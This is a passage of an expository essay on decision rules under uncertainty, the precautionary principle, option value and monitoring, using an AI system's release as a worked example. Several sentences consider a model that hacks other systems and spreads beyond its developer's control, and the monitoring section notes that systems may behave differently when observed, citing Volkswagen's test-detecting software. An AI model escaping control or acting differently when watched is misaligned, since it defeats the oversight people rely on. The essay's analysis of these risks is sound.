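Full release is best if $p$ is below about 2%, limited release is best from there up to about 57%, and withholding is best above that. Hurwicz's rule gave the same boundaries in reverse, at 0.98 (1 − 0.02) and 0.43 (1 − 0.57). The boundaries match because no choice in this table does better with a faulty system than with a sound one, so a weight on the best case works like a probability that the system is sound. The two rules can lead to different choices in a table with more states, or with a choice that is beneficial only if there is a fault.

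A formal argument also supports choosing in this way. Luce and Raiffa, mostly following Chernoff, list several conditions that a reasonable rule might meet. For example, adding an option should never make a rejected one acceptable, and if two choices are equally good, tossing a coin between them should be just as good. They report that anyone who meets a certain set of these conditions picks only options that would be best under some fixed set of probabilities, and in that sense acts as if she had probabilities even if she says she has none.

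But those conditions alone don't determine the probabilities. If she also holds that the labels on the states make no difference, each state must get the same probability, which is the principle of indifference again. With a probability of 1/2 for a fault, limited release averages 10 and withholding 0, so she allows the limited release. If an engineer then points out that the fault could be in the hardware or the software, there are three states, the probability of a fault rises to 2/3, and limited release averages about −13. She now withholds the system, although the engineer has told her nothing about how likely a fault is.

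Someone who rejects equal probabilities still has to supply a number, and it may be as arbitrary as some of the estimates of extinction risk. But she often needs to know only whether the number is above or below the threshold at which the better choice changes. Two experts who put the chance of a fault at 5% and 50% should both favour limited release, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Experts who say 1% and 3% should choose differently, but the choice hardly matters at those probabilities. The expected loss from wrongly choosing limited release at 1% is about 10, and the expected loss from wrongly choosing full release at 3% is about 9. Choosing full release is a much worse mistake when the chance of a fault is much higher, with an expected loss of 172 at 20%.

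### The worst average in a range

A regulator who can't defend a single probability may still be able to defend a range. For example, her evidence might show only that the chance of a fault is between 1% and 20%.

| Choice | Average at 1% | Average at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full release | 89 | −120 |
| Limited release | 78.6 | 52 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 |

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives conditions under which a person considers each option's lowest average result across a set of probabilities and chooses the option for which it is highest. Under this rule, the regulator chooses limited release, whose lowest average is 52. If her range of probabilities narrowed to a single number, she would choose the option with the highest average. If it ran from 0 to 100%, each option's lowest average would be its worst result, and the rule would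 be the same as maximin.

This rule fits the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn. The chance of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the lowest expected payoff is $0 for a bet on black and about $33 for a bet on red. For bets on two colours, it is about $33 for "red or yellow" and $67 for "black or yellow".

Someone who has a best estimate as well as a range may find it too pessimistic to consider only the worst probability. Ellsberg suggested taking a weighted average of the result under the best estimate and the minimum result, giving the estimate more weight the more the decision-maker trusts it. If the regulator's best estimate is 1.5%, full release averages 83.5 and limited release 77.9. But full release has a much lower minimum than limited release, so it comes out ahead only if she gives her estimate a weight of more than about 97%.

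Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can lead a person to refuse free information, for the same reason that the listener might have paid not to hear the machine's report on the coin. Suppose the regulator knows from earlier systems that the chance of a fault is exactly 10%, so she plans a limited release, with an average of 66. A laboratory then offers her a free scan that comes out dark for faulty systems and light for sound ones, or the reverse, but nobody knows which. After either result, she would have to treat the chance of a fault as anything from 0 to 100%. The minimum average for limited release would then fall to −60, and she would withhold the system. She would therefore decline the scan and go ahead with the limited release.

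If the laboratory sends her the image anyway, she abandons a plan that had an average of 66 however the shades worked.

She could decide beforehand to ignore the scan, as the listener could with the report, but she would then be following a plan she would reject if she applied her rule again. The example is extreme because ordinary tests come with some evidence about what their results mean. She would also do well to find out how the scanner works before looking at the image, an example of the value of learning before choosing.

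### Why no rule has every attractive property

Each rule so far has failed in some way that another avoids. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) listed properties that seem desirable in a rule and worked out which rules have them. The table uses four properties of this kind. The last column shows the rule that gives every state the same probability.

| Property | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz | Equal probabilities |
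| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting one state into two identical ones changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding the same bonus to every choice in one state changes nothing | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding an option never changes the order of the others | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A choice that is never worse and sometimes better always ranks higher | No | No | No | Yes |

The insurance payment was an example of the second property, which TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010) calls bonus invariance. The last property is easy to overlook, and maximin violates it. If the regulator could withhold the system in a way that gained 10 when it was sound and still gained nothing when it was faulty, she should prefer that to ordinary withholding, but maximin ranks the two equally because their worst results are the same. Luce and Raiffa note that maximin and Hurwicz's rule can be repaired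 by first removing every option that another one beats in this way.

No rule can have a "Yes" in every row, as Gustafsson proved by building on Milnor's work. His proof starts with two choices. Choice A yields 2 if the system is sound and 1 if it is faulty, while choice B yields 1 if it is sound and 2 if it is faulty. Someone with no idea which state is more likely has no reason to prefer either choice, so A and B are equally good. Gustafsson then splits the faulty state into hardware and software faults and adds a third choice, C.

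| Choice | Sound | Hardware fault | Software fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If splitting a state and adding an option change nothing, A and B are still equally good. B and C differ only in that the 1 and a 2 are swapped between "sound" and "software fault", so they are also equally good. A and C must then be equally good. But C is never worse than A and is better if there is a hardware fault, so at least one of the assumptions must be dropped.

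Gustafsson concludes that people can't reject assigning equal probabilities to states just because the result depends on how the states are divided, since every plausible rival has the same problem. He considers settling the division by counting two states as different only if some possible choice would have different outcomes in them. This would probably create an enormous number of states, because for almost any difference one can invent a choice whose outcome depends on it.

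The proof applies only if the decision-maker has no reason to think any state more likely than another, even after the split. If she has evidence that the chance of a fault is about 10%, splitting the fault into two kinds divides that 10% between them, so the averages stay the same. Even rough evidence about how likely a fault is may therefore help her more than a better rule for choosing without such evidence.

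### Choices that hold across rules

Since these rules are all imperfect, the regulator might combine them by majority vote. In the release table, limited release would do well. But Luce and Raiffa show that a majority vote can also fail, by producing a circular ranking. In one of their examples, two out of three rules rank the first option above the second, two rank the second above the third, and two rank the third above the first.

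It is safer to look for comparisons that hold whatever her attitude to caution. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a preference objectively rational if the preferred choice has at least as high an average as the alternative under every probability in the set. With a range of 1% to 20%, limited release passes this test against withholding because its average is never below 52. An optimist and a pessimist who both accept the range should agree on this. They may still disagree about full release, which has the higher average at 1% and a much lower one at 20%.

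The case against full release also does not require a precise estimate of the size of the disaster. Minimax regret, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with the same range, both favor limited release if the loss from fully releasing a faulty system exceeds 140, so their recommendation is the same whether the loss is 1,000 or a million. Someone who uses a single probability needs a better estimate, because full release is the best choice below a fault probability of about 2% if the loss is 1,000, but only below about 0.002% if it is a million.

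The other entries in the table can matter more. Maximin led to withholding only because withholding has a value of 0 in both columns. If keeping a sound system from patients who needed it counted as a loss of 70, the worst result of withholding would be −70, and under maximin she would choose limited release instead. As noted earlier, doing nothing can also be dangerous, and a table that omits those dangers makes withholding look safer than it is.

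The case for limited release depends on the claim that it would lose only 60 if the system were faulty. If the loss were 150, a regulator who minimised her largest regret would withhold the system, but one who used the 1% to 20% range would still allow limited release for losses up to 320. If the first users could copy the system and pass it on, the loss might be the full 1,000. Limited release would then be worse than full release with a sound system and no better with a faulty one, so a regulator should not choose it under any of these rules.

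## When the precautionary principle applies

Many governments have signed treaties or passed laws containing the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. German environmental policy relied on an early form in the 1970s, and Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) reported that variations had appeared in at least fourteen international documents.

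Much of the precautionary principle's appeal comes from past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, which people kept using because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time researchers established the link, it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

### Harm, evidence and remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that every version of the principle specifies a kind of harm, a standard of evidence that an activity could cause that harm, and a remedy (recounted in Turner and Hartzell, 2004, *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*). Changing any of these three parts gives a different rule. The table compares the United Nations' World Charter for Nature and *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* with a statement by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists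 who met at the Wingspread conference.

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Harm to nature | Possible effects not fully understood | Do not proceed |
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
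| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Any harm to human health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |

The Rio version is the mildest. Turner and Hartzell note that someone who takes no precautions still complies with it, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason.

The burden of proof in the Wingspread version can matter a great deal when evidence is thin. Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide, and the only study of its effect on bees is inconclusive. The pesticide goes on sale if opponents have to prove harm, but not if the company has to prove safety. The rule also affects how much evidence people collect. A company that must show safety has a reason to run more studies, while one that can sell until somebody proves harm may prefer not to run them.

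A company only has to meet a set standard of evidence, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects as a misconception the objection, sometimes made by critics, that nobody can prove a product absolutely safe. But the regulator has to choose a standard that somebody could meet. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that a product harms fewer than one user in a million would require about three million users without a single case of harm, before anyone was allowed to use it.

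### The charge that it forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance. They require a regulator to act against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But every option carries some such risk, he argues, including regulation and doing nothing, so a regulator who followed the rule could not choose any of them.

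Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* discusses the example of antibiotics, which doctors often give patients before surgery to prevent infection. Withholding them puts the patient at risk, but giving them routinely helps resistant bacteria evolve. The strong version of the principle forbids both policies.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they look at one danger at a time. They mind losses more than missed gains, and many believe nature is essentially benign. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, which is why plane crashes cause more public concern than heat waves.

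Defenders of the principle mostly dispute his first premise, since few official versions apply to every risk, however small. They add that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. But a rule that covers only catastrophes still has the same problem if a mere possibility counts as evidence. Manson compared such a rule to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because he might punish unbelief for ever. But God might instead punish people who believe only as a precaution. Similarly, banning a pesticide might conceivably cause a famine and then a war.

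Requiring a minimum of evidence rules out fanciful stories like that one. But Steel points out that the problem remains, because the harm done by a precaution sometimes meets the same standard. Antibiotic resistance, for example, is a well-documented danger.

Weak versions face the opposite complaint. Sunstein (2008) wrote in *Precautions & nature* that no reasonable person could object to them, and critics have concluded that they are empty. But people have repeatedly opposed regulation on the ground that nobody had fully proved the harm, which suggests that weak versions are not empty. Weak versions also limit how officials may decide. If officials may not treat uncertainty as a reason for delay, they can't insist on a cost-benefit analysis that needs probabilities nobody has.

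### Peterson's proof

The philosopher Martin Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, claimed that no version could reasonably guide decisions with possibly fatal outcomes. He offered two proofs. The more powerful one, as Boyer-Kassem (2017) explains in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, shows that four premises contradict one another:

- If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, the other act is preferable, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
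- If a good outcome becomes less likely relative to a slightly worse one, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
- If one act turns out at least as well as another in all circumstances, the other is not preferable.
- People can rank all the acts consistently.

Peterson thought every supporter of precaution should accept the first premise. He thought the other three were reasonable, so he rejected the first.

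A table that Boyer-Kassem adapts from Steel to illustrate the second premise also shows where the conflict comes from.

| Gain | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Act B | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Act B is less likely than A to give the best result, but also less likely to give the worst. Both have an average gain of zero, so someone who accepts exact trade-offs could call them equally good. But if only the loss of 10 counts as fatal, and reducing its probability from 25% to 15% is enough for the first premise to apply, then B is preferable to A and the two can't be equally good.

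Boyer-Kassem rejects the premise about trade-offs. If some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit could outweigh them, people who care about precaution have no reason to accept exact compensation. He also objects to the wording of the first premise, which compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. An act with a single fatal outcome at 10% could then count as worse than one with five fatal outcomes at 5% each, although the second act is two and a half times as likely to be fatal. Peterson also assumed that people can list all the possible outcomes, but nobody had thought of some of the harms that precaution is meant to prevent, such as the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer.

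However, if no benefit could justify any increase in the risk of catastrophe, regulators could allow hardly anything. Most defenders of the principle therefore let regulators ignore small risks. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) proved that this version also conflicts with conditions that seem reasonable.

A regulator who ignores small *increases* in risk could approve 100 changes in a row, each bringing some benefit and adding a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. She would prefer each step to the one before it, but she would prefer the starting point to the end, where the risk is ten percentage points higher. If she instead ignores any risk below a fixed level, such as 1%, she might approve 100 unrelated products that each have a 0.9% chance of causing a catastrophe. Together they have about a 60% chance of causing at least one. To avoid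 this, she would have to assess the combined risk of every product she will ever consider.

*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) extends Peterson's results to cases in which people can't compare all the likelihoods or values. One of its proofs concerns a rule under which two acts with the same chance of catastrophe must both be acceptable. Suppose two drugs each kill 1% of patients, but one cures 60% and the other 40%. The first is clearly better, so a rule that makes both acceptable is wrong. But a defender could drop the clause about equal chances, and Stewart acknowledges that some might want to.

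Stefánsson notes that a supporter of precaution can read such proofs as a list of principles to give up. That reading seems right. The proofs count strongly against using the precautionary principle as a general method of choosing between policies, but a regulator could still reasonably follow it in a narrower set of cases if she can say which ones.

### Narrowing the principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say which cases those are in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He kept maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, but only for decisions that meet four conditions:

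- The probabilities are unknown or extremely unreliable.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above what the cautious choice guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

His everyday example of a decision that meets these conditions is buying insurance.

Gardiner's conditions would change the advice to the regulator with the unexplained system. Maximin alone required her to withhold it, and so to reject even a limited release, which could lose at most 60. If that loss is tolerable, Gardiner's third condition fails and his rule doesn't tell her to withhold the system. The second condition also fails if patients badly need what the system offers.

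Steel mainly objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision easy. When caution requires giving up little and prevents a catastrophe, many other rules lead to the same choice, so these cases don't show what to do when caution requires giving up a lot. Sunstein likewise thinks that most real disputes involve hard trade-offs. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes even the claim that Gardiner's rule matches people's intuitions, and finds that a few practices from navigation match them better.

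Steel lets regulators adjust the harm, the evidence and the remedy to each case, as long as they never use uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. He adds two limits. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly precaution among those that pass this test.

Suppose a regulator wants to ban a pesticide because it could possibly cause a catastrophe. The ban could possibly cause one too, through failed harvests, so the same reasoning would rule out the ban. Steel discusses a stricter version of the precautionary principle, which applies only if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity can lead to a catastrophe. Under this version, the regulator can support the ban consistently, because biologists can explain how the pesticide might wipe out pollinating insects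 across a continent, but nobody can give a comparable account of how the ban would cause a famine. If keeping the pesticide off flowering crops would protect the insects just as well, she should choose that instead, because it costs less.

This is the most useful of the repairs because it makes people examine the precaution as critically as the threat. It helps less when both pose plausible dangers. Stefánsson mentions proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which might prevent a climate catastrophe but could also have terrible unforeseen effects. A regulator can look for a milder precaution or raise the standard of evidence, but if both dangers still qualify, she has to compare them by some other method.

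### Risks of irreversible ruin

The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb and four co-authors defended a strong version of the principle for one kind of harm in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They were concerned with *ruin*, a loss from which nobody can recover, on a scale that affects everyone. If each exposure to a risk has the same small chance $p$ of causing ruin, the chance that it happens at some point in $n$ exposures is

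$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin reaches 63% after 10,000 exposures. A gambler can recover from most losses by continuing to play, but not after losing everything. Taleb and his co-authors concluded that anyone whose actions create a risk of global ruin should have to show that those actions are safe. They applied this rule to genetically modified crops, because plants reproduce and spread, and treated nuclear accidents as a more local danger.

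However, the formula assumes that the chance stays the same every year. If it is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total can never exceed 2%. The chance could fall in this way if people learn to control a technology, or if the danger comes mainly from its introduction. Giving up a technology may also carry some risk of ruin, for example by removing a defence against a pandemic. A rule against every chance of ruin, however small, would then forbid both using the technology and giving it up, as Sunstein argued.

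The choice of genetically modified crops as an example is also open to dispute. Conventional breeding produces new combinations of genes too, and Weitzman thought that few modified crops could outcompete wild plants. The argument about repeated exposure is sound, and it is a good reason to treat irreversible harm differently from harm that people can repair. But it can't establish that a particular crop could cause irreversible harm, which is a question for biologists.

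### Whether opacity meets the evidence condition

The World Charter for Nature comes closest to treating ignorance as sufficient reason for precaution. It calls for stopping activities whose possible effects people don't fully understand, but this applies to activities that are likely to pose a significant risk to nature, so it still requires some sign of danger.

Under Steel's consistency test, not knowing how a technology works is not enough to justify restricting it. The same reasoning would also forbid the restriction, because the regulator would be interfering with an economy that nobody fully understands.

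Even the systems that people understand least can meet Steel's requirement of a plausible mechanism, because the relevant mechanism is the route from a system's behaviour to the harm. People can often describe that route without knowing what produces the behaviour. For example, they can see that a large dog could injure a toddler without knowing why dogs bite. The philosopher David Resnik has argued that analogy and precedent can also make a threat plausible.

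When a system has a credible way to cause serious harm, the risk is harder to dismiss if people don't know how the system works. An engineer who understands a machine may be able to prove that it can't reach a dangerous state, while someone without that knowledge has to rely on its track record or on barriers around it. The European Environment Agency recommends comparing how much people know about a substance or technology with how much they don't.

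Opacity also affects which precautions make sense. Turner and Hartzell ask how anyone could identify the most effective precaution without understanding the causes. A company that doesn't know why its AI model sometimes gives dangerous advice can't be sure that retraining it will help. Barring the model from certain uses works whatever the cause, so not knowing the mechanism is a reason to prefer simple limits on use over targeted repairs.

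Toxicologists routinely allow for this kind of ignorance by taking a dose that proved acceptable in animals and dividing it, usually by 100, to set a limit for people. If 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight was acceptable for rats, the limit for people would be 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. This puts the caution into the decision rather than the forecast, so toxicologists can use the factor of 100 without believing that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats. They can replace it when they learn more.

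#### A drug, a mosquito and a model

The precautionary principle does not support banning lithium, even though its mechanism remains in dispute. The drug can directly harm only the people who take it, and doctors can stop the treatment. A ban would expose many patients to relapse, a well-documented danger, to guard against harms that decades of use have not revealed.

The case for caution is stronger before a drug has a track record. *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (Peterson, 2007) begins with the trial of an antibody called TGN1412, which made six healthy volunteers critically ill in March 2006. But the harm could not spread from them to anyone else.

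An organism that spreads by itself can be more dangerous even if people understand it much better. Biologists have built *gene drives*, which are genes that copy themselves so that nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit them, instead of the usual half. If a share $q$ of the copies of a gene in a population of mosquitoes carry a perfect drive, and the mosquitoes mate at random, the share in the next generation is

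$$1-(1-q)^2$$

A gene drive that starts at a frequency of 1% in a mosquito population reaches 92% after eight generations, unless it harms its carriers or the mosquitoes evolve resistance. Nobody could recall the mosquitoes once the drive had spread. The case for precaution rests on the scale of the change, the difficulty of undoing it, and uncertainty about its effects on other species.

But Gardiner's second condition may fail, since malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year and a successful drive could prevent many of those deaths. Steel's approach would lead a regulator to look for a less drastic option, such as a drive designed to die out after a few generations.

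Whether the precautionary principle applies to a powerful trained model depends on what the model can do and what it can reach. A model that is good at finding security flaws and can run programs on computers connected to the internet could break into other systems, either by itself or on someone's instructions. That is a credible route to harm whether or not anyone can explain the model's inner workings. The scale of the harm depends on how many important systems share the same flaws. The harm would be hard to reverse if copies of the model spread beyond its developer's control, or if the developer had published the weights, which nobody can take back. These dangers are much smaller if the model runs on an isolated machine and a person checks everything it produces.

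Emergent misalignment adds to the evidence by showing that training can produce broad misbehaviour that developers didn't intend. There is more dispute about how much people would lose by being cautious. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases soon will think that any delay does serious harm. A consistency test can still distinguish between precautions by whether they could plausibly lead to catastrophe themselves. Delaying one model for a few months of testing seldom would, but a permanent worldwide ban on AI might, if it left people without a defence they later needed.

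### False alarms

A regulator who acts early will sometimes act against a harmless product. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad that mistake is compared with missing a real danger. If missing a real danger is 20 times as bad, she should act whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Most of the products she acts against could then be harmless without her being too cautious. If nearly all of them turned out to be dangerous, she might well be waiting too long.

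In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) reviewed dozens of cases that critics had called needless regulation and accepted only a handful as real false alarms. One was the American response to swine flu in 1976, when the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener that caused bladder tumours in rats, was another false alarm. American law required a warning label on products containing it from 1977 until 2000. The requirement ended because researchers had worked out that the tumours depended on features of rat urine that people don't share.

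This review is good evidence against the claim that regulators constantly respond to false alarms, since many of the critics' examples did not hold up. But we can't use it to estimate how often warnings are false. The cases came from critics' complaints, so they were not a representative sample of warnings. Hansen and Tickner also set aside warnings that had not led to regulation and cases in which scientists still disagreed about the danger. Treating those cases differently would have changed the count. No list of this kind can include useful products that companies never developed because they expected regulators to refuse them.

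### Evidence and the burden of proof for AI

The International AI Safety Report (second edition, February 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems change faster than evidence about their risks can be collected. A government that acts early may commit itself to measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

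In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should base AI policy on evidence and adopt policies that produce more of it. They favour testing models before release, requiring companies to disclose more, and protecting outside researchers who look for faults.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is more suspicious of demands for evidence. It points out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used such demands to delay regulation for decades. AI companies also control much of the information needed to show that their products are dangerous. If governments wait for strong evidence of danger before requiring companies to share that information, they may never get the evidence.

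The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Casper and his co-authors also give priority to rules that help people find and study risks. Such rules are easy to defend on precautionary grounds. The economist Alan Randall argues that a remedy needs less evidence to justify it if it is likely to produce new evidence, and a duty to test a model and report the results is usually much less burdensome than a ban. The harder disagreement is about how strong the evidence must be before a government restricts a model, and neither the duty to test nor the dilemma itself resolves it.

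Some laws already require developers to supply evidence. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report on their assessments of those risks when they release a new frontier model, one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power.

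These laws shift only part of the burden of proof. A drug company normally can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved its evidence, but neither law requires official approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model. China's rules are closer to those for drugs. Companies there must complete a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, although much of that assessment concerns forbidden content. In Europe, officials can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk, but they have to justify doing so, partly with evidence the company has produced.

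## Monitoring, staged commitment and the value of waiting

A regulator who can't yet tell whether a new system is safe may be able to postpone her decision until she knows more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why waiting can be worth some sacrifice. A country that leaves a valley wild can still build a dam there later, but it can't get the valley back once it has built the dam. If people expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an *option value*, the gain from keeping a choice open until they know more.

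An invented system shows how to calculate it. The system has a 20% chance of being faulty. If it is sound, it yields 10 in each of two periods. If it is faulty, it costs 50 once the regulator has committed to it. Committing now is worth, on average,

$$0.8 \times 20 - 0.2 \times 50 = 6$$

Alternatively, she could wait one period while engineers run a test that always gives the right answer. She would lose the first period's benefit but would never commit to a faulty system, so waiting is worth

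$$0.8 \times 10 = 8$$

Committing now looks attractive because 6 is more than 0, but that compares it only with never committing. Waiting is better by 2.

Real tests miss things. If the test catches only a fraction $d$ of faults and gives no false alarms, going ahead unless it signals a fault is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times (1-d) \times 50 = 10d - 2$$

Waiting therefore beats committing now only if $d$ is above 0.8. With a test that catches 70% of faults, waiting is worth only 5, less than committing now. If the test also rejects a fraction $f$ of sound systems, the value of waiting falls to $10d - 2 - 8f$. Even a test that catches every fault is then not worth waiting for if it rejects more than a quarter of sound systems.

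Waiting is better in this example because the loss from a mistake is so large. If the regulator could withdraw a faulty system quickly enough to cut that loss from 50 to 10, committing now would be worth 14. Waiting for a perfect test is better only when the loss is above 40, so being able to withdraw a system quickly can substitute for waiting.

Some faults appear only in use, and then waiting by itself teaches nobody anything. She can still commit in stages. Suppose she releases the system to a tenth of its users in the first period, which yields 1 if it is sound and costs 5 if it is faulty. If the trial always reveals a fault, it is worth

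$$0.8 \times (1 + 10) - 0.2 \times 5 = 7.8$$

That is nearly as good as waiting for the perfect test. A smaller trial would do less damage but would be more likely to miss a rare fault.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British academic who studied technology policy, described a difficulty with this approach in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

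Companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run more smoothly. By the time governments started to restrict it in the 1970s, refineries and millions of cars depended on it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Public health experts had warned about the lead in 1925, so ignorance was only part of the reason for the delay.

Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct and continuing to look for signs that they were wrong. A staged release can reveal harm sooner, and a way to withdraw the product keeps control possible for longer. But technologies differ greatly in how quickly they become hard to control. The owner of a website can change it for every visitor decades after launch, while a company that publishes an AI model's weights can't recall them even a day later.

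### When expected learning justifies more caution now

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that expecting to know more later is a reason to be more careful now only under a fairly restrictive condition. They considered a substance that people like to consume but that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on how much has built up over time. They compared two societies with the same beliefs about the danger, only one of which expects to learn more before the next period, and asked which should consume less today.

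In this model, expected learning has two opposite effects on early prevention. A society that expects news can adjust its later consumption to it, so it will be better off on average and has less reason to hold back now. But its future is also more variable, because it will react strongly to the news, and people often save more when their future is more uncertain. Expected learning justifies more early prevention only if this precautionary effect is stronger.

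Gollier and colleagues expressed the condition in terms of the utility function $v$, which gives the value people get from consumption. *Absolute risk aversion*, $A$, measures how much people dislike risk, and *prudence*, $P$, measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier:

$$A = -\frac{v''}{v'} \qquad P = -\frac{v'''}{v''}$$

The precautionary effect is stronger only if $P$ is greater than $2A$. In Weitzman's formula, where an extra unit of consumption is worth $c^{-\eta}$, $A$ is $\eta/c$ and $P$ is $(\eta+1)/c$, so $\eta$ must be less than 1. With $\eta = 2$, the value in Weitzman's example of a catastrophe, the condition fails, and the prospect of learning is a reason to consume a little more of the substance now. Estimates of $\eta$ range from 0.1 to 100.

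The effect can be large. In a simulation with $\eta = 0.5$, the fastest learning that Gollier and colleagues considered reduced present consumption from 10 units to 4. If people also couldn't remove the substance faster than it decayed naturally, consumption fell below 2. Irreversibility always favours caution, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry had found, but with $\eta = 2$ it works against the other effects, so the total effect can be either more or less caution. Gollier and Treich later concluded that, for this reason, the advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty has a weak economic basis.

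These results concern only the *extra* caution that expected learning justifies. A society with $\eta = 2$ may have good reasons to avoid a possibly toxic substance even if it never expects to learn more about it. The regulator in the earlier example averaged her gains and losses and only had to decide when to start, so option value was the only effect that mattered.

### What monitoring needs

Watching a system in use helps people avoid harm only if four conditions hold:

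- An early sign of the harm appears in a form that people can observe.
- They have enough time to respond before the harm becomes serious.
- Somebody has the power to stop the system and is willing to use it.
- The system behaves under observation as it does elsewhere.

Drug regulation meets these conditions better than most fields. Companies usually test a drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on a few hundred patients, and then on a few thousand. After approval, doctors report suspected side effects. The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, went through all these stages, but its main danger still took years to establish.

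American regulators approved the painkiller rofecoxib in May 1999. It became popular with arthritis patients because it was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In 2000, a trial with more than 8,000 patients found heart attacks in 0.4% of those who took rofecoxib and 0.1% of those who took naproxen, an older drug. Merck, which made rofecoxib, suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. A warning was added to the label in April 2002. More than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib by the time Merck withdrew it in September 2004. The withdrawal followed a placebo trial with about 2,600 patients, which found 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year with rofecoxib and 0.78 with a placebo.

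Doctors' reports could hardly have settled the question, because people need a comparison group to see that a drug is causing a common illness. At the rates in the placebo trial, a doctor with 50 such patients would see about two of these events in five years if none of them took rofecoxib and about four if all of them did. Heart attacks are common enough among older patients that nobody would notice the difference in a single practice. The damage from thalidomide was easier to recognise because babies are very rarely born with such malformed limbs.

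The early sign can also be clear but come too late. In the TGN1412 trial, the six volunteers received the antibody about ten minutes apart, and the first symptoms took an hour or more to appear, so all six had received it before anyone fell ill. European regulators later advised researchers to treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the next.

Being able to stop something does not always prevent the damage. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't receive a correction, and people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike then began releasing such updates in stages. Those with the power to stop something may also be unwilling to use it. Merck was selling about $2.5 billion of the drug rofecoxib a year, which gave it a strong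 reason to prefer the harmless explanation of an ambiguous result.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a system that behaved differently when tested. Their software detected the official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which repeating the official test would not have revealed. Researchers found the excess by attaching measuring equipment to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

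### How updates weaken a record

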